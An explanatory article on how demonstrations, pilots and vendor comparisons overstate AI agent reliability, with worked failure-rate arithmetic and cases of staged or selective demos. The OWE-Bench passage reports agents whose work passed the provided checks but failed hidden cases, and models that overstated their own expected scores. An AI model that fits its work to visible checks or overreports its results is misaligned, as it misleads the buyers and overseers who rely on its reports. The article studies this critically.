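# Why demonstrations overstate AI agent reliability and how to test agents against real usage

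## What reliability means and what a demonstration can show

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps. Typically, a language model chooses the steps, and the agent acts through tools such as search, databases or code. A customer-service agent, for example, may read a complaint, look up the account, check the refund policy and issue the refund. Vendors often demonstrate an agent by having it complete a handful of tasks before an audience. Buyers also need to know how often it will fail on the tasks their own customers and staff give it.

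*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) follows the American National Standards Institute in defining reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. By this definition, an agent's reliability can only be stated for a given amount of work under given conditions.

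Most AI testing has not tried to measure that quantity. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Software engineers faced a similar gap between test results and real-world performance decades ago, and much of their vocabulary suits agents.

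### Demands, failures and oracles

A demand, or task, is one complete piece of work, from the request to the end state. Where it begins and ends depends on the service. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline of agents that looks up the official hazard statements for chemicals, where one demand is one substance. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) discusses a customer-support system where one demand is a whole conversation about a billing dispute. The conversation starts with a new request and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a human, gives up or reaches a preset limit on the interaction.

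An agent's failure rate depends on whether you count replies or whole disputes. Suppose 2% of an agent's replies are wrong, a dispute takes ten replies, and one wrong reply is enough for the dispute to fail. If the errors are independent, the agent fails on about 18% of disputes.

A failure is a demand on which the agent does not deliver the required service, judged by a criterion fixed before testing. The criterion has to cover ambiguous outcomes such as a hand-over to a human, which a buyer may regard as good service or as the cost the agent was supposed to remove. Severity also matters. In Zhao's example, only serious failures count, such as materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is over.

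The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a program check, a human reviewer or a model acting as judge. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop, uses a simple program check. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one a correct agent would have left, and the agent passes only if the two match.

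A check like that is easy to run and repeat, but it can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but never verifies the caller's identity. A check of the final database would find nothing wrong. Answer keys contain mistakes as well. The same researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. A measured failure rate therefore includes the oracle's errors as well as the agent's.

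An operational profile lists the kinds of demand that a system receives in use and the probability of each. A buyer can estimate one largely from records of past work.

### From the profile to a failure probability

The failure probability is the chance that the agent fails on the next demand drawn from the operational profile. Divide the demands into K types. Let p₁ be the share of the first type and θ₁ the agent's failure rate on it, and so on for the rest. Then

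θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

Each product is the chance that the next demand belongs to that type and the agent fails on it. Because every demand belongs to exactly one type, the products add up to the overall chance of failure. The failure rate within a type is an average over the demands of that type and over repeated runs, since an agent can succeed on a request in one run and fail on it in another.

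The following chapters use an invented example in which a company wants to buy an agent to handle its billing enquiries. Routine questions make up 70% of the enquiries, disputes 25% and account closures 5%.

| Type of demand | Share of demands | Failure rate | Contribution to overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Dispute | 25% | 8% | 2.0% |
| Account closure | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
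| All demands | 100% | | 4.2% |

The agent fails on 4.2% of the demands it receives. Closures make up 5% of demands but more than a third of failures, so a test that left them out would give a failure probability of under 3%.

If demands are independent, the probability that N in a row all succeed is (1 − θ)ᴺ. For the billing agent, that is 65% for ten demands and a little over 1% for a hundred.

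### Why two users of one agent meet different reliability

In the formula, only the failure rates describe the agent, while the shares describe whoever is using it. This is the core of Zhao's argument that reliability is specific to users. If a second company used the same billing agent, and 95% of its enquiries were routine, 4% were disputes and 1% were closures, the failure probability would drop to about 1.6%. At a third company with the same agent, but with 40% routine enquiries, 35% disputes and 25% closures, it would rise to 10.7%.

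A model's failure rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks it is given. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested language models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions, one with yes/no answers and one with multiple-choice answers at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the first and 55.2% on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The researchers then varied the assumed mix. Given these scores, raising the share of multiple-choice questions from 10% to 90% would raise GPT-4o's failure rate from about 13% to about 41%, and Sonnet 4.5's from about 11% to about 15%. A buyer who does not know the mix can therefore predict GPT-4o's failure rate much less precisely than Sonnet 4.5's.

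Those mixes are hypothetical examples, not measured usage. The 55.2% also calls for some caution, because the paper's discussion of its plotted estimates for that test ranks GPT-4o above two models that beat it in the table of scores. The arithmetic holds whichever ranking is right, because it applies to any system with uneven failure rates.

Tunctürk and colleagues found similar unevenness in an agent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read the hazard page for a chemical, it made no errors in 18 runs on substances with a single hazard statement, but failed in 7 of 69 runs on substances with two or more. They assumed that 80% of demands would be of the harder type, which gives a plain weighted failure rate of about 8%. If only 20% were, the rate would be about 2%. The evidence is thin because the runs covered nine substances, about ten times each, and all seven failures came from one substance. The failures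 are therefore closer to one hard case than to seven independent ones.

Besides their mix of work, users can differ in what they count as a failure and what they allow the agent to do. One company may count a slow but correct answer as a failure where another does not. An agent that is only allowed to recommend a refund cannot fail by paying the wrong amount. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists autonomy, operating context and the authority to act among the factors that an agent's reliability depends on.

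Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition currently transfers directly to agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It can also meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed profile of use to average over, and the software and data around it keep changing. Zhao accepts that these difficulties make modelling much harder but denies that they change what reliability means. But Zhao's paper covers language-model services and leaves a full framework for agents to later research. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use can make one outcome depend on an earlier one.

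The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rabanser and colleagues want formal definitions of failure, exposure and operating conditions in the long run, but object to assuming them now. Their objection is hard to answer for a general assistant on the open web, but easier for a billing agent with a few tools and a written policy. The agent's owner can log what customers ask, and the buyer can decide what counts as a failure before testing.

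### Testing to find faults and testing to decide on acceptance

A tester who wants to improve an agent picks cases that seem likely to break it, because each failure reveals something to fix. A buyer deciding whether to accept the agent needs cases that resemble the work it will be given. Zhao calls these debug testing and acceptance testing, and compares them to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner follows a set protocol and decides whether the learner may drive.

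An engineer looking for faults in the billing agent might test it on 80 closures, 15 disputes and 5 routine questions, and would expect about 25 failures. A hundred tests in the proportions of real use would produce about four. The engineer's tests are far more useful for finding what to repair, but their 25% failure rate is about six times what the company would experience. Counting faults can also misrepresent how often the agent would fail in use, because some faults surface only once in thousands of years of running, as in IBM data that Zhao cites.

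The distinction is old. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) observed that earlier comparisons had scored testing methods by their chance of detecting at least one failure. A method can score well on that measure by finding trivial faults, yet leave the program less reliable than a rival method would. The paper compared two approaches mathematically by how reliable the program was after repairs, and found that neither was better in general. Assessing reliability, however, required selecting tests at random from the operational profile.

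Hard benchmarks are closer to fault-finding. Their designers often choose difficult tasks because easy ones do not separate strong models from weak ones. The final score weights each kind of task by how many the benchmark includes, and those weights may not match anyone's work. Statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) provides methods for estimating both. These methods address one weakness of a raw score, but a company's billing enquiries may still be a different population from the questions that resemble the benchmark's.

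Benchmark results can still be useful to a buyer. Zhao accepts them as evidence about reliability where someone can justify the link between the benchmark's tasks and the intended use, and reweighting can sometimes supply part of that link. Without it, a higher score may not mean steadier behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but a combined score for consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence improved only a little. The combined score is not a failure probability either, but this result is evidence against using leaderboard scores to judge dependability.

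The buyer has to state in advance what result would be good enough to accept the agent. The company in the example will accept the billing agent only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is below 2.5%. This bound is calculated from the test results so that, at the stated confidence, the true failure probability lies below it. Zhao proposes claims of this form, but calls the criterion illustrative and its threshold hypothetical. Zhao's criterion covers only serious failures in billing disputes, while the company counts every failure on all three types of demand.

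Comparing the upper bound with the threshold is stricter than comparing the measured rate. In Zhao's illustration, the tests give an estimate of 1.8%, well under the threshold, but the upper bound is 2.9%, which exceeds it, so the buyer declines. The agent may well be good enough, but the tests have not yet shown that it is.

Given the rates in the table, the company should reject the billing agent, because its failure probability of 4.2% is above the 2.5% limit. But the company cannot see those rates and must decide from its tests. If it draws the tests at random from the profile and judges them correctly, an agent with a true failure probability of 2.5% or more will pass under the rule at most one time in twenty. A separate calculation is needed to find how many tests give a good agent a fair chance of passing.

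### What a demonstration establishes

A successful demonstration proves that the agent can do the task under the conditions shown. Once the billing agent has closed an account in front of the buyer, the buyer knows that it can reach the account system, has the necessary permissions and can follow the closure procedure, at least for that request and that version of the model, its instructions and its tools. This is useful evidence for a buyer who suspected that no agent could do the task, and statistics on easier tasks could not provide it.

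The demonstration shows that the chance of success on that demand is above zero, but it is very weak evidence of how far above. The billing agent fails on 30% of closures, by far its worst type of demand, yet a demonstration of one randomly chosen closure would still succeed seven times in ten.

A longer demonstration adds only modest evidence of reliability. Suppose the company drew ten enquiries at random from its own records for the demonstration, and the agent handled all ten correctly. An agent with a failure probability of 4.2% would do that 65% of the time, and one exactly at the 2.5% threshold would do it 78% of the time, so ten successes favour the better agent by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Even this evidence depends on the random draw, and in most demonstrations the presenter chooses the requests.

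## How demonstrations select favourable inputs and runs

Besides choosing the requests, the presenter usually controls how many times the agent tries each one, which systems and data it works with, how much people help it, and which parts of the recording the audience sees. Each of these choices can raise the apparent success rate without improving the agent.

### Inputs

If the presenter picks ten routine questions, the billing agent will handle all ten successfully about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). That falls to 65% for ten requests from the real mix and to under 3% for ten account closures.

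A presenter who knows the agent well can also choose easier inputs within a type. Suppose the agent always handles the simpler half of closures correctly but succeeds on only 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate on closures is 70%, but a presenter who can recognise the simple ones can show only successes.

Devin, a software-engineering agent from the company Cognition, is a well-documented early case. In March 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described an agent that could plan and carry out complex engineering tasks. A video showed it completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. A team at the AI company Answer.AI then used Devin for a month and reported every task in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025).

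| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

The team regarded the Upwork job as the first kind of work. Devin had two of its three successes in that kind, and none in nine tasks on existing code. Those numbers are too small to establish a difference, and the team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. The twenty tasks were also not a random sample of anyone's work. At least three failures involved nbdev, a development tool that Answer.AI relies on, so another company's tasks might have suited Devin better.

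None of this contradicts the video, since an agent that succeeds on 15% of tasks can succeed on the one shown there. At launch, Cognition had reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. That figure gave buyers a better idea of what to expect than the video did, though its closeness to Answer.AI's 15% is probably a coincidence. Cognition does not appear to have replied publicly to Answer.AI.

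An engineer at another AI company, Liquid AI, had a similar experience. In *Testing Devin* (2024), Devin fully completed only the simplest of ten tasks and partly completed another. Four months later, the engineer was paying $500 a month to use Devin on personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) says that it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex, but was worth the money because it was equivalent to several interns. An agent that often fails can still be good value when its failures do little harm and somebody checks the work. These trials tested Devin in 2024 and early 2025, and current agents are far more capable.

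A viewer can guard against hand-picked inputs by bringing requests that the presenter has not seen, ideally drawn at random from recent records. If privacy rules or set-up work make that impossible, the viewer can ask who chose the examples and from how many candidates. The viewer can also ask to see a request of the same type on which the agent failed. If the vendor cannot produce one, either the agent is unusually reliable or the vendor has very few test results.

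### Attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds on a particular request with probability p, and the presenter records k independent attempts. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one good take is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 30% and five takes, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 take | 5 takes | 10 takes | 20 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
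| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Extra takes also make a success much weaker evidence of reliability. If the presenter had only one attempt, an agent that works 90% of the time is three times as likely to produce a success as one that works 30% of the time. If the presenter could keep the best of five, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

This calculation applies only if 30% is the agent's success rate on that particular request. An agent that always succeeds on three requests in ten and always fails on the other seven also averages 30%, but retrying the failed requests never helps, so its average pass@5 is still 30%.

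Testers estimate pass@k for a task from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the chance that k runs picked from the record are all failures. With three successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting 0.3 into the first formula instead gives 83%. This shortcut gives too low a result on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

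A high pass@k is useful when it is easy to tell good attempts from bad ones, for example when a program has to pass an existing set of tests. It is less useful for a billing agent, because closing the wrong account harms a customer even if a later attempt would have succeeded.

OpenAI described a selection of this kind in February 2026, after running an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct. It withdrew an earlier claim about a sixth after experts examined it. The model was still in training during the attempts. It solved two problems at first, and later versions solved at least three more by OpenAI's estimate. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, asked for clearer proofs after experts commented, and for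 some problems chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed this and conceded that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* says the human prompting broke the rules, and reports that OpenAI later believed a simple prompting strategy could beat such challenges.

The organisers tightened the procedure for a second round that year. They admitted only publicly available models and, according to Harvard FAS, ran each query themselves. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of ten new problems and that the best system, which Swiss and Danish researchers had built around the same model, solved six or seven. The models and problems had changed, so comparing the rounds does not show how much the retries had helped. But the second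 round did give outsiders a score from a test whose conditions the vendor had not controlled.

A viewer can find out about discarded takes by asking how many times the agent tried the request, including rehearsals, and for the log of every attempt. Asking the presenter to run the same request again is even simpler. An agent with a 30% success rate has a 70% chance of failing that second run.

### Environment

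Presenters usually prepare the accounts, data and software that the agent will use, which can prevent failures that would occur in live service. Suppose an agent completes 95% of tasks in a prepared environment where no call to an outside system fails. In live service, each call fails 2% of the time and the agent cannot recover from a failed call. If each task needs five calls, the agent's success rate falls to 0.95 × 0.98⁵, or about 86%.

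Tesla's 2016 video of a car supposedly driving itself combined a prepared environment with discarded runs and human help. Its tagline said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming in a 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash. *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (Claims Journal, 2023) reports his testimony that the car was not using technology Tesla had deployed. Boing Boing (2023) reports that the car followed a predetermined route and that human drivers intervened to take control. On test runs along that route, it made mistakes and crashed into a fence, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla mentioned none of this in the video. Elluswamy said Tesla had meant to portray what was possible to build, not what customers could get in 2016.

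Viewers can often check software demonstrations themselves. In January 2026 the coding-tools company Cursor reported that its agents had worked for close to a week on a web browser and written over a million lines of code. Its chief executive wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". A pseudonymous developer tried to build it from the published code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that a search back through 100 saved versions found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor's own report had not identified a working version.

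Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, said he would not delete Chrome for the browser, but thought it was better than anything earlier models could have built (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The programmer Simon Willison did get the browser to run and published screenshots (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). The critic then used a single agent to build a smaller browser in three days, and Willison found that it worked too (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). So agents could build a basic browser, but the critic had been right that Cursor's post gave readers no way to confirm it.

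A viewer should ask for the exact version of the agent, the output it produced, instructions for running both, and a list of everything the presenter set up beforehand. The viewer can then test all of these together by repeating the demonstration on their own systems.

### Hidden human help

If an agent succeeds on its own with probability p, and a human helper rescues a share h of its failures, the audience sees a success rate of

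p + (1 − p)h

If an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks by itself and a helper rescues nine in ten of its failures, it appears to succeed 93% of the time. In the extreme case, the agent never succeeds by itself, and the helper produces every success the audience sees.

Presto Automation, a US restaurant technology company, came close to that extreme with a system for taking drive-through orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the case in its order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto told investors that its system had "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but this figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. When Presto first deployed its own technology in September 2022, off-site workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A more advanced version, on trial from June 2023, still needed them for about 70% of orders,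 so the AI completed only about 30% alone.

Some of the rates Presto published came from restaurants using another company's technology, and Presto had not independently verified them. Its executives had warned one another that the terms would mislead customers and investors. Presto explained its reliance on human workers in filings in late 2023, after it had learned of the investigation. It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

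Anyone reading an automation rate should check whose work it counts as human. That should include the vendor's employees and contractors as well as the buyer's staff, and a log should record who or what performed each step. Sending fifty requests at once at an odd hour is another rough check, because requests back up much sooner when people handle them than when software does.

### Editing

A recording can also combine the good parts of several runs. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the task in 35% of continuous runs (0.9¹⁰). If the presenter films each step twice and keeps the better take, the chance of a recording with no errors rises to 90% (0.99¹⁰).

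Editing the waits out of a recorded demonstration hides slow replies. If one reply in five takes so long that a caller would hang up, the edited recording makes an 80% success rate look like 100%.

In December 2023, Google released a video that seemed to show a person talking to its Gemini model, which watched their hands and drawings and answered at once. The video's description disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google also admitted the AI had not been responding to voice or video. *Is Google's Gemini AI sizzle reel a little too good to be true?* reports that Google told a Bloomberg columnist that staff had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage.

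Google vice-president Sissie Hsiao defended the film as "completely real", apart from the shortening, in an interview with Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. Oriol Vinyals, who led Google's deep-learning research, also said the prompts and outputs were real, and pointed to a blog post in which Google had explained its method. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* quotes Google's admission that the model sometimes failed the game with cups. Every output may have been genuine, but viewers thought they were watching a spoken conversation over live video, which never happened.

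Viewers could detect most editing if a demonstration were presented as an uncut recording with a visible clock. They also need the log of what the agent received, because even uncut footage of someone speaking does not prove that the agent received what they said.

### Rehearsal and deception

Most of this selection is ordinary preparation. A presenter can check that the login works, pick an example the audience can follow and cut two minutes of waiting without doing anything wrong, as long as nobody treats the result as a success rate. The demonstration becomes deceptive when the presenter knowingly misleads the audience about what the agent did.

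The SEC found Presto's statements false and misleading, and Tesla's tagline described a driver who did nothing. Google's film is harder to classify because Google disclosed its method the day it released the film, but in a separate post that many viewers would never open. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its retries, and even Cursor's critic accepted that the company had never explicitly claimed its browser worked.

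The best of five takes is equally unrepresentative whether the presenter chose it to deceive the audience or to save them time. If the presenter discloses the number of takes, a buyer can allow for the selection when estimating the agent's failure rate.

### Publishing the best of several variants

Developers can select among versions of a model as well as among runs. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

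Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many private variants on the Arena and published a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release. Each score depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes. A developer that picks the highest-scoring variant tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good, so the published score is too high on average.

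The researchers tried this on the live ranking. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the uncertainty intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is within normal statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise by keeping the higher score. If the reported intervals of roughly ±21 points are 95% intervals, they imply a standard error of about 11. With normally distributed errors, the better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points above its true level on average, and the best of 27 about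 22 points above.

LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. More votes make each score less noisy, which could explain why this estimate is lower despite the larger number of tests. LMArena also rejected the paper's simulated gains because their size depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The simulations are unreliable anyway, because the paper reports about 100 points for ten variants in one passage but about 50 for twenty in another.

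As LMArena argued, votes collected after release remove the part of the selected variant's gain that came from luck. The variant keeps any real advantage with Arena voters, which may or may not carry over to other work. LMArena regards finding the strongest variant as a proper use of a benchmark. It denied favouring large developers, saying that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Willison thought its first reply missed the point, because developers could still submit dozens of models and keep the losing scores secret.

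Meta's entry raised a separate problem because the Llama 4 Maverick variant on the ranking was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. LMArena added the publicly released version and said Meta should have made the tuning clearer, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", as The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports.

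The operators have since tightened the rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score from anonymous testing stays preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. A developer that wants a score listed before full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and the policy does not require them to publish how many they tried.

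## Why pilots and vendor comparisons can still mislead

A pilot is a limited trial with a customer before full deployment. It avoids some of the problems of a demonstration because the agent handles real work and the vendor cannot choose every request. But somebody still decides who takes part, what data the agent works with, who helps it and when the trial ends. Those decisions can make the measured failure rate much lower than the rate in normal use, even when everyone is honest.

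### How pilots differ from normal use

If a company fills a pilot with volunteers, they may bring simpler problems and word their requests more clearly than other people. Suppose the volunteers who try the billing agent send 88% routine questions, 10% disputes and 2% closures. The agent fails on 2.3% of their requests, compared with 4.2% of the company's full workload. Dropouts can widen the difference, because a customer whose dispute goes badly may go back to the telephone line, and their later disputes then never enter the figures. The company can avoid both problems by sending a random share of all incoming enquiries to the agent and counting a customer who gives up as a failure.

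Before the pilot, staff may also merge duplicate accounts and correct old addresses to give the agent a fair start. Suppose 10% of requests concern accounts with errors like these, and the agent fails on 25% of those requests but only 1.9% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is again 4.2%, but a pilot on cleaned accounts would show 1.9%. Cleaning the accounts for the pilot is fair only if the company will clean all its accounts and keep them clean.

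Pilots also commonly limit an agent to a narrow scope, and the limit often remains after the pilot. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 68% of the deployed agents in their survey took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Teams they interviewed said they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts could check the output. Such limits are a sensible way to make a service reliable, but the measured failure rate then applies only to the limited service. If the company pilots the billing agent on routine questions alone, it will measure a failure rate of about 1% but won't learn how often the agent fails on closures.

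The vendor's engineers may watch a pilot closely, restart the agent when it stalls and correct mistakes before customers notice. If they catch half the failures, a billing agent that fails on 4.2% of demands will seem to fail on only 2.1%. One engineer might manage that for 50 demands a day but not for 5,000. The buyer should count each intervention as a failure unless the contract provides the same support after the pilot. US law applies a similar principle to major weapon systems. Section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code keeps the contractor's employees out of operational tests, except in roles they would also have when forces use the system in combat.

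Engineers who see an agent's failures in a trial will try to fix them. Suppose the agent fails on eight of 200 trial requests. The vendor adds an instruction for each of the eight, runs all 200 again and reports no failures. If the new instructions help only with those eight requests, the measured failure rate has fallen from 4% to zero while the rate on new requests has hardly changed. Better fixes would also help with similar requests, but rerunning the same 200 cannot show whether these fixes do.

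Stopping a trial as soon as the agent passes makes a company much more likely to accept an agent that fails too often. Suppose the company drops its upper-bound rule and accepts any agent with a measured failure rate of 2.5% or less. If it checks once, after 200 demands, the agent with a true failure rate of 4.2% passes about 15% of the time. If it checks after every 40 demands and stops at the first passing result, the same agent passes about 58% of the time. Most of the increase comes from the first check, which the agent passes if it fails at most once in 40 demands. The company can prevent this by fixing the number of demands in advance or by using a statistical rule designed for repeated checks.

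### Picking the winner

Comparing vendors adds a bias that would remain even if every trial were a perfect random sample. Suppose five agents all have a true success rate of 80%, and the buyer scores each on its own sample of 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

The highest of five independent values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the mean. The best score should therefore average about 86.6% (80 + 1.16 × 5.7). An exact calculation, which counts successes in whole numbers, gives 86.4%. The winner will score 90% or more in about one comparison in five.

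Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, credit Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the "optimizer's curse". Luck inflates the winner's score, as it does for the best of several variants on Chatbot Arena. If the buyer gives the winner 50 fresh tasks, its expected score is 80%. The new score may still be too high or too low, but the selection no longer biases it upwards. The buyer has to use the new score alone, because averaging it with the old one would leave about half the bias.

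Giving all five agents the same tasks also reduces the bias, because an easy set of tasks raises every score rather than helping one agent win. The buyer may still overestimate all five if the tasks happen to be easy.

Choosing the best agent and predicting its performance are different problems. Suppose agent A's true success rate is 85% and agent B's is 80%, but in the trial A scores 84% and B scores 88%. The buyer picks B and expects 88%, which is 8 points above B's true rate and 3 points above the true rate of A, the better agent. The buyer loses 5 points by choosing the wrong agent. Berman and colleagues call this loss regret and show that it always equals the difference between the two errors.

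In the paper's simulations, no method of correcting the scores was best for every purpose. Uncorrected scores from all the data were best for choosing a winner, and they also predicted its performance well when the options differed greatly. When the options were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased predictions. This method picks the winner on one part of the data, estimates its performance on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Corrections can make the estimate noisier, which matters to a company deciding whether a new agent beats its existing system. A buyer who can run more tests can avoid much of this trade-off by using all the trial results to choose the winner and a fresh sample to predict its performance.

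Choosing the best of several agents also weakens the company's acceptance rule. An agent with a true failure probability of 2.5% passes at most one time in twenty, but if five such agents are each tested on a separate sample, the chance that at least one passes can reach 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, warn that standard measures of uncertainty are invalid for a winner selected this way, and offer a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias. A simpler remedy is to require a 99% upper bound from each agent. This brings the combined risk back below 5%, but a good agent then needs more tests to have a fair chance of passing.

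### Visible cases and hidden cases

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance can drop between the cases a developer works with and new ones. It gave AI agents 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an aircraft and reconstructing machine parts from drawings. Experts recruited through Mercor wrote the tasks. The agents had 4 to 18 hours for each task and received examples, data or tests to guide their work. A separate program then scored the finished work on hidden cases.

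Fourteen models attempted every task eight times. A score of 0 represents no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 represents an exact answer or an estimate of the best attainable result. On 21 tasks, the researchers could apply the same scoring formula to the provided cases and the hidden ones. On average, the agents' work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. The three strongest models would have scored 64 on the provided cases but scored 48 on the hidden ones.

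| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap, in points | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | 0.0 to 54.3 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 10.3 to 34.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 | −2.6 to 69.9 |

The gap was at most 3.1 points on five tasks where the two sets were of the same kind: chess puzzles, seismic wave simulation, concrete building design, and two tasks about running language models faster. It was largest on diagnosing faults in unfamiliar machines and filling cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions, which both required work to carry over to new conditions. Scores on the provided cases were 67 and 70 points too high on these two tasks.

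Those two tasks account for much of the overall pattern. Without them, the average gap across all tasks falls to 12 points. The average for tasks whose hidden cases differ by design falls to 9, slightly below the average for tasks with the same kind of cases in both sets. A formal change in the test data was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gap. The gap seems to depend on whether the hidden cases exercise something the agent never tested. In one task with the same kind of cases in both sets, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up individual practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them all.

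The most worrying result for a buyer is that about one in seven attempts at the software tasks (134 of 896) passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. When the researchers asked each model to predict its hidden scores from a log of its work, the predictions were 21 points too high on average. Extra checking on the same provided cases did not help in a follow-up experiment on two tasks.

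The provided cases were much better for comparing models than for predicting their scores. The provided and hidden cases ranked the fourteen models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose scores on the two sets differed by 35 points. It ranked eighth on the hidden cases but would have ranked fifth on the provided ones.

Cole and colleagues caution that a gap between scores on known and hidden cases does not prove overfitting (fitting work too closely to the known cases), because the hidden cases may be harder. They also selected tasks that frontier agents found difficult. The benchmark tested products that agents had built and tuned, whereas in a pilot the vendor tunes the agent. A buyer therefore cannot correct a pilot result by subtracting 18 points. The benchmark does show that a high score on familiar cases can conceal serious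 failures, and that the size of the error is hard to guess without new cases.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

People often cite a 95% failure rate for pilots as evidence that agents are unreliable. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at MIT by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

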